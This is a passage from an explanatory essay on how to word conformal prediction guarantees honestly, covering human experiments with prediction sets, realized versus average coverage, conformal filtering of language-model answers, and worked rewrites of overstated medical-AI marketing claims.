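Hullman accepts the limitations that Recht lists but rejects the conclusion. Hullman argues that no method captures all of our uncertainty, so we have to judge each one by its use in a particular decision and by what people would do without it. The example is a doctor who diagnoses a skin condition with help from a neural network. Seeing several candidates might remind a hurried doctor of a condition that a single best guess would have left out, but it might also distract the doctor with conditions that don't apply. Hullman adds that Recht seems to overlook versions of conformal prediction with separate guarantees for each class.

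Recht and Hullman agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a prediction set is for. Recht judges a set by its guarantee, which he finds weak, while Hullman considers how seeing the set may change a person's thinking. In a follow-up post, Hullman says that a set with a bad guarantee can still be useful if it encourages broader thinking. That is a reasonable defence of showing sets to doctors, but it leaves little reason to advertise the guarantee. If a set helps by suggesting alternatives, a list of the model's five most likely diagnoses might help just as much.

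Average coverage suits some users. In a comment on Hullman's post about misconceptions, a reader who works with health insurance claims reported very good coverage over long periods, including through Covid. The reader thought it made sense to set an overall error rate for large batches of predictions, but saw much less reason to care about that rate for one patient deciding whether to have a biopsy. The theorem guarantees an average over many predictions, which is useful to an insurer because its gains and losses also average out over thousands of similar forecasts, while a patient has only one outcome.

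### Experiments with people

Experiments can partly answer whether sets improve decisions. Hullman's follow-up describes *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, a study from Hullman's own laboratory. People labelled images with no help, with the model's top guess, with its top ten guesses, or with a conformal set calibrated for 95% coverage. The top guess and the top ten came with the model's probabilities. Some images resembled the training data, and the researchers had altered others so that they didn't.

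On familiar images, the sets offered little advantage over the top guess or the top ten, and they lowered average accuracy for some types of image. They averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On altered images, people were slightly more accurate with the sets than with either alternative, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. Some people saw more than 100 labels at once.

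The benefit appeared on altered images, which weren't exchangeable with the calibration images, so the theorem no longer applied. Coverage happened to hold anyway. The conformal sets contained the right label for 95% of the altered images that people saw, compared with 83% for the top ten guesses and 70% for the top guess. People with the sets may have done better because they saw the right label more often. Because coverage held, the experiment can't show what happens when a set's stated coverage is wrong, and Hullman says that ideally it would have included such cases.

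A second experiment had a more favourable result. In a comment under Hullman's first post, its researchers described a preregistered randomized trial in which people worked with either conformal sets, whose size varies with the model's uncertainty, or sets of a fixed size. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, by a statistically significant margin. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the trial supports letting the size vary. It doesn't show whether people would have done worse with similar sets that had no guarantee.

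Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions, but physicians are hard to recruit. A volunteer labelling photographs faces no consequences for a mistake and can't order another test, so we can't tell from either experiment how a doctor would use a set of diagnoses. A hospital could test this by giving some doctors conformal sets and others an equally long list of the model's top guesses, then comparing the accuracy of their final diagnoses.

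## Write a statement of what is and is not certified

Kladny and colleagues end their critique by asking for communication standards that explain "what can and cannot be expected from a deployed conformal predictor". They worry that clinicians, regulators and other non-specialists will misread guarantees that are mathematically correct. Even they describe the guarantee in their introduction as holding "for any new patient case", which a doctor could take as a promise about each patient.

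Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose something similar for automated fact-checkers, programs that label public claims true or false. Each verdict would come with a "warrant", a separate statement of what the system guarantees and on what grounds, which other people can check. For each type of guarantee, they list its form, what must hold for it to mean anything and how it fails. They list conformal prediction as bounding the probability of error, requiring exchangeability and failing under distribution shift.

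That is a good start, but anyone deciding whether to use a particular system needs to know more about it.

### The eight parts

Suppose a company sells a tool that suggests causes of sudden headache from a list of twelve. Its brochure says that the tool is "guaranteed to include the right diagnosis for your patient". The company calibrated the tool at a 95% target. It can begin to correct the brochure by filling in eight parts and marking each one as proved, measured or assumed:

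| Part | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Certified event | The tool's list contains the diagnosis that a neurologist recorded at discharge | Assumed to be what doctors need |
| Level | At least 95% on average; at least 93.8% for this system, with 95% confidence | Proved, if the assumptions hold |
| What the probability averages over | For the 95%, calibration sets and patients; for the 93.8%, this system's future patients | Proved, if the assumptions hold |
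| Population and dates | Adults with sudden headache at one hospital, January to December 2025 | Later patients assumed to be similar |
| Size | 1,000 patients, one visit each | Measured |
| Source of the labels | One neurologist per patient; a second agreed in 188 of 200 cases | Agreement measured, correctness assumed |
| System version | Model 2.3, with the threshold set on 12 January 2026 | Measured if the software logs its version, otherwise assumed |
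| Changes that void the result | A new model, threshold, scanner, referral rule or list of diagnoses; use at another hospital | Assumed not to have happened |

The 93.8% comes from the Beta distribution for realized coverage. It is lower than 95% because it allows for an unlucky calibration set.

The wording of a claim should show whether it is proved, measured or assumed. "Guaranteed" should be used only for what is proved, in a sentence that also states the conditions. A measured result should be in the past tense with its sample size, as in "The list contained the diagnosis for 376 of 400 patients." Changing this to "The list contains the diagnosis 94% of the time" would turn the result into a forecast. An assumption should be introduced with "if".

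*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a paper on radiotherapy planning, states its proved guarantee well. It says that, under exchangeability, the set contains the true value with at least the desired probability, "marginally over the calibration and test data". This gives the event, the probability level, what the probability is averaged over, and the main assumption.

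The statement should give the measured coverage beside the proved level, even when the measured coverage is lower. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, four of the five kidney disease models met the 90% target on patients from the original dataset, but the fifth covered only 80.3%. The paper attributes the shortfall to that model's badly calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation, because it should make the prediction sets larger, not lower their coverage. The reported coverage figures are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 patients, so chance may explain much of the shortfall.

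The same paper describes the much larger drop on intensive care patients as "not a failure of the conformal method itself". This is true, but it doesn't help a ward already using the model, so the statement has to name such a change in advance.

### What stronger wording costs

An ordinary conformal threshold supports a claim about an average. Some methods support stronger claims, and *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) presents one for language models. The table uses a 90% target, and every row still depends on matching data and trustworthy labels.

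| Method | Guarantee | Wording it supports | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split method | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | "Averaged over calibration sets and patients, at least 90% of lists contain the diagnosis." | At least 9 calibration cases |
| Bound on realized coverage | P(realized coverage ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ | "We are 95% confident that this system's lists will contain the diagnosis for at least 90% of patients." | At least 29 cases, and larger sets |
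| Separate threshold for each group | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X in group G) ≥ 1 − α | "On average, at least 90% of lists for patients over 65 contain the diagnosis." | At least 9 cases in every group |
| Separate threshold for each diagnosis | P(Y ∈ C(X), given Y = y) ≥ 1 − α | "On average, the list includes haemorrhage for at least 90% of patients who have one." | At least 9 cases of every diagnosis |
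| Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | P(no false claim remains, given prompt in G) = 1 − α | "On average, 90% of filtered answers on each named topic contain no false claim." | Thousands of labelled answers in their experiments, and more deletions on hard topics |
| Cherian and colleagues, adaptive level | P(no false claim remains, given p in I and prompt in G) = average of p in that group | "Of the answers we mark as 60% to 65% reliable, 60% to 65% contain no false claim, on average." | As above, and a lower stated level for many answers |

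In the last row, p is the probability the system gives for an answer, and I is a range such as 60% to 65%.

**Realized coverage.** Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test are general methods for limiting the error rate of one finished system with a chosen confidence. Risk-controlling prediction sets require an error rate that can't rise as the sets grow. Learn then Test runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold, so it also works for error rates that can rise.

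For plain coverage, a team can get the same kind of guarantee by using a higher threshold. It can also keep the ordinary threshold and advertise a lower number. The table shows both options for a 90% target and 95% confidence:

| Calibration cases | Coverage the ordinary threshold can promise | Rank needed to promise 90% | Average coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 80% | 29 instead of 27 | 96.7% |
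| 100 | 85% | 96 instead of 91 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 916 instead of 901 | 91.5% |

The stronger guarantee makes the prediction sets only slightly larger when there are 1,000 calibration cases. With 100, the team has to run the system at about 95% average coverage to guarantee 90%, which enlarges the sets more. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations, in which the ordinary guarantee was a fair guide to one system's coverage with 1,000 calibration points but not with 100.

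The size of the promise also depends on which bound the team uses. Duchi gives a short proof that realized coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least

1 − e^(−2nγ²).

With 1,000 independent cases and 95% confidence, γ is 3.9 percentage points. A sharper bound in the same paper reduces this to 2.8 points, and the exact calculation behind the table gives 1.6. All three are valid, so a team that quotes the simplest one states a weaker guarantee than it could.

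Group guarantees require more data because each group needs its own evidence. In Duchi's bound, the possible shortfall in coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of patients is about three times as large as the shortfall for all patients.

Suppose 14 of the headache tool's 1,000 calibration patients had a brain haemorrhage. That is too few for a separate 95% guarantee, which needs 19, but enough for a 90% guarantee if the company uses the highest of the 14 scores as the threshold for haemorrhage. The tool would then probably list haemorrhage for many more patients who don't have one. Its realized coverage of haemorrhages would also have a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of being below 80%.

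No amount of data earns the words "for your patient" without further assumptions.

### Cherian, Gibbs and Candès on language models

Cherian and colleagues try to fix two problems with claim filtering: its error rate varies with the topic, and it deletes too many claims. They replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt and the answer.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often readers viewed the person's page. With the new method, it stayed close to the target in all five popularity groups, because the filter deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. A biography counted as a success if it had at most three false claims, so a product built this way couldn't call its biographies "90% factual" without explaining that criterion.

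The adaptive version adjusts the stated probability instead of deleting more text. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering the answer at a 90% level removed nearly everything, while their method lowered the level to 63% and kept almost the whole answer. Across their medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, and the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

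They also trained a better confidence score, which raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a fixed 90% level. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and current models would probably allow higher levels with fewer deletions.

The medical experiment needed a lot of data, with 1,421 questions to train the score and choose the levels and another 2,354 to calibrate. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which another language model had written. Only 201 of the questions had reference answers from physicians.

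The wording has to match the groups that the team used. Cherian and colleagues suggest grouping questions by medical area, but their medical experiment used the lengths of the prompt and answer, statistics of the confidence scores, and ranges of the stated probability. Their experiment therefore supports a claim about all answers marked 60% to 65%, but not about the cardiology answers among them.

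The paper's guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so it doesn't support a claim about one installed system. The paper uses α for the stated probability of being correct in its introduction but for the error rate in its theorem, so anyone copying the formula should check which meaning applies.

### Rewriting the diagnostic claim

The brochure claimed "guaranteed to include the right diagnosis for your patient". The guarantee is an average over patients, so it doesn't apply to "your patient" in particular, and it covers the recorded diagnosis, which may not be the right one. A first revision might read, "Guaranteed to include the recorded diagnosis for 95% of patients." This still omits the conditions for the guarantee and doesn't indicate which diagnoses the tool misses.

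The company then tests the tool on 400 later patients at the same hospital. The list contains the recorded diagnosis for 376 of them. Six patients had a haemorrhage, and the list included it for five. A paper's abstract could say:

> We calibrated the tool at a 95% target on 1,000 adults who came to one hospital with sudden headache in 2025. If later patients are exchangeable with them, the tool's list of diagnoses contains the neurologist's recorded diagnosis with probability at least 95%, averaged over calibration sets and patients. In 400 patients from January to April 2026, the list contained the recorded diagnosis for 376 (94.0%, 95% interval 91% to 96%) and averaged 2.8 diagnoses. It included haemorrhage for five of the six patients who had one.

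The product page has less room and readers with less statistical training, so it should lead with the measured result:

> This tool suggests possible causes of sudden headache. When we tested version 2.3 on 400 patients at one hospital in early 2026, the list left out the final diagnosis for 6 patients in every 100. It can miss a brain haemorrhage. We have not tested it at other hospitals.

A clinician needs to know what to do with the list:

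> In testing at this hospital, the final diagnosis was missing from the list for 6 patients in 100. We don't know how likely that is for your patient, and a short list doesn't mean the diagnosis is certain. The tool missed one of six haemorrhages, so it can't be relied on to rule one out.

Only the abstract mentions the theorem. The other two texts report what happened in the test, so they would still be true if the company had guessed the threshold.

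### Rewriting the language-model claim

Suppose another company sells an assistant that answers doctors' questions about medicines and filters out doubtful statements. The company advertises the answers as "guaranteed 95% factual". This could mean that 95% of statements are true, that 95% of answers contain no false statement, or that each answer has a 95% chance of being right. The guarantee from claim filtering is closest to the second meaning, so a first revision might be "At least 95% of answers contain no false statement."

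The company's test results show what is wrong with that sentence. It calibrated the filter on 500 questions, using labels from an LLM judge, and tested it on 500 more. The judge found no false statement in 474 of the filtered answers, or 94.8%. But 90 of those were empty, so only 384 of the 410 non-empty answers passed, or 93.7%. Pharmacists then checked a random 200 of the 384 and found errors in eight. If the rest have the same error rate, about 369 of the 410 non-empty answers are free of errors, or 90%. The true figure is a little higher if the judge rejected some good answers.

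For an abstract, the company could write:

> We calibrated the filter at a 95% target on 500 questions from hospital doctors, asked between March and May 2026. If later questions are exchangeable with these, a filtered answer has at least a 95% probability, averaged over calibration sets and questions, of containing no statement that our LLM judge would mark as false. Empty answers count as successes. On 500 further questions, the success rate was 94.8%, and 18% of answers were empty. Pharmacists found errors in eight of 200 non-empty answers that the judge had passed.

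For the product page:

> The assistant removes statements that it rates as unreliable. In June 2026, we tested version 4.1 on 500 questions from hospital doctors. It removed every statement from 18% of its answers. We estimate that about one in ten of the remaining answers contained an error.

And for a clinician:

> Expect an error in about one answer in ten. The filter can also delete true warnings, so a drug may be unsafe even if the answer mentions no risk. Check doses and interactions in the formulary before you prescribe.

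The company may dislike replacing "guaranteed 95%" with "one in ten", but one in ten is the error rate for a doctor who sees only the non-empty answers.

### Caveats already in print

Some researchers have published good caveats. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to combine uncertainty from noise in the data with uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge in numerical predictions. Its appendix states that "caution is required when communicating conformal guarantees to practitioners". It mentions small calibration sets and changing populations, and adds that average coverage does not show whether a method ranks cases correctly by uncertainty, which matters when people use the ranking to decide which cases to review.

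They are equally clear that the usual finite-sample guarantee doesn't apply to the version of their own method that they recommend, because it tunes two settings on the same data that it uses for calibration. They also offer a version that keeps the data separate and has the guarantee, but they prefer the first because it makes better use of the data. This is a reasonable choice, and readers can see that coverage for the recommended version is measured rather than guaranteed.

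Their warning that some conformal methods fail "catastrophically" after slight departures from exchangeability goes too far, depending on what counts as slight. If 5% of new patients are unlike any in the calibration set and the rest are unchanged, average coverage can fall from 90% to 85.5% at worst, though coverage among the unfamiliar 5% could be zero.

*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) includes a short impact statement saying that average coverage doesn't imply coverage for subgroups, that guarantees may not hold after a distribution shift, and that a deployed system can fall below its target coverage. The paper speeds up full conformal prediction, which uses all the labelled data for both fitting and calibration but must refit the classifier for each candidate label.

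More importantly, the researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the coverage proof applies to their general procedure, but not when they combine it with the fast solver from their main experiments. The abstract mentions the solver in the sentence after the formal guarantee, so many readers will assume that the guarantee covers both. In tests, the solver performed much like exact recomputation. With an average of four calibration images per class, coverage was 88.2% with the solver and 88.3% with exact recomputation, against a 90% target. The researchers leave this shortfall for future work.

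They also found that coverage varied less between calibration sets than with the split method. Duchi notes that full conformal methods can't in general guarantee the realized coverage of one system without stronger assumptions, so this measured advantage doesn't justify the wording in the second row of the methods table.

Shihab and Afrin write in their ethics statement that coverage doesn't establish that an LLM judge is "unbiased, accurate, or suitable for autonomous decisions". They say users should treat a large prediction set as an abstention and not force it into a single verdict. They also warn that the groups a team defines can hide or encode demographic differences, so each use needs its own review of fairness and privacy.

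Their theorem puts the assumptions into the formula itself:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ − τ − κ.

δ allows for uncertainty about the size of each group, and τ and κ are the penalties for shifts that group sizes don't capture. A labelled audit can sometimes show that τ and κ are not both zero. In 16 of 336 transfers between tasks, the audit gave a positive lower limit for their sum, the largest being 0.074. With a 90% target, the proved level for that transfer is at most 82.6%, even before subtracting δ. Shihab and Afrin point out that passing the audit doesn't prove the penalties are zero.

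Even careful writers can accidentally claim a different guarantee from the one certified. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate conformal prediction with a fact-checker that may abstain, and promise a limit on the error rate among the items it accepts. An ordinary conformal threshold doesn't provide that limit, because its guarantee is for the error rate over all items, accepted or not.

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

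Kladny and colleagues explain that medical AI systems count as medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees in the United States and the Medical Device Regulation covers in Europe. Regulators in both places rely on standards and guidance that emphasize continuous monitoring, transparency and interpretable outputs, especially when a model changes after release. The traceability requirements in FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, include calibrated uncertainty outputs.

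"Calibrated" can describe either a model's probabilities or a conformal threshold. The headache tool could reach 95% coverage while its probabilities were badly wrong, so a company that claims to meet the guideline should say which kind of calibration it has checked.

For fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues argue that two European laws create demand for evidence that an auditor can check, although neither law names fact-checking systems. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent yearly audits of how they reduce risks. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment (unrelated to conformal prediction) before a high-risk system goes into use.

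An auditor could check most of the eight parts against records, including the calibration date, the software version and the source of the labels. The auditor could also check whether any of the changes that void the result has happened since.
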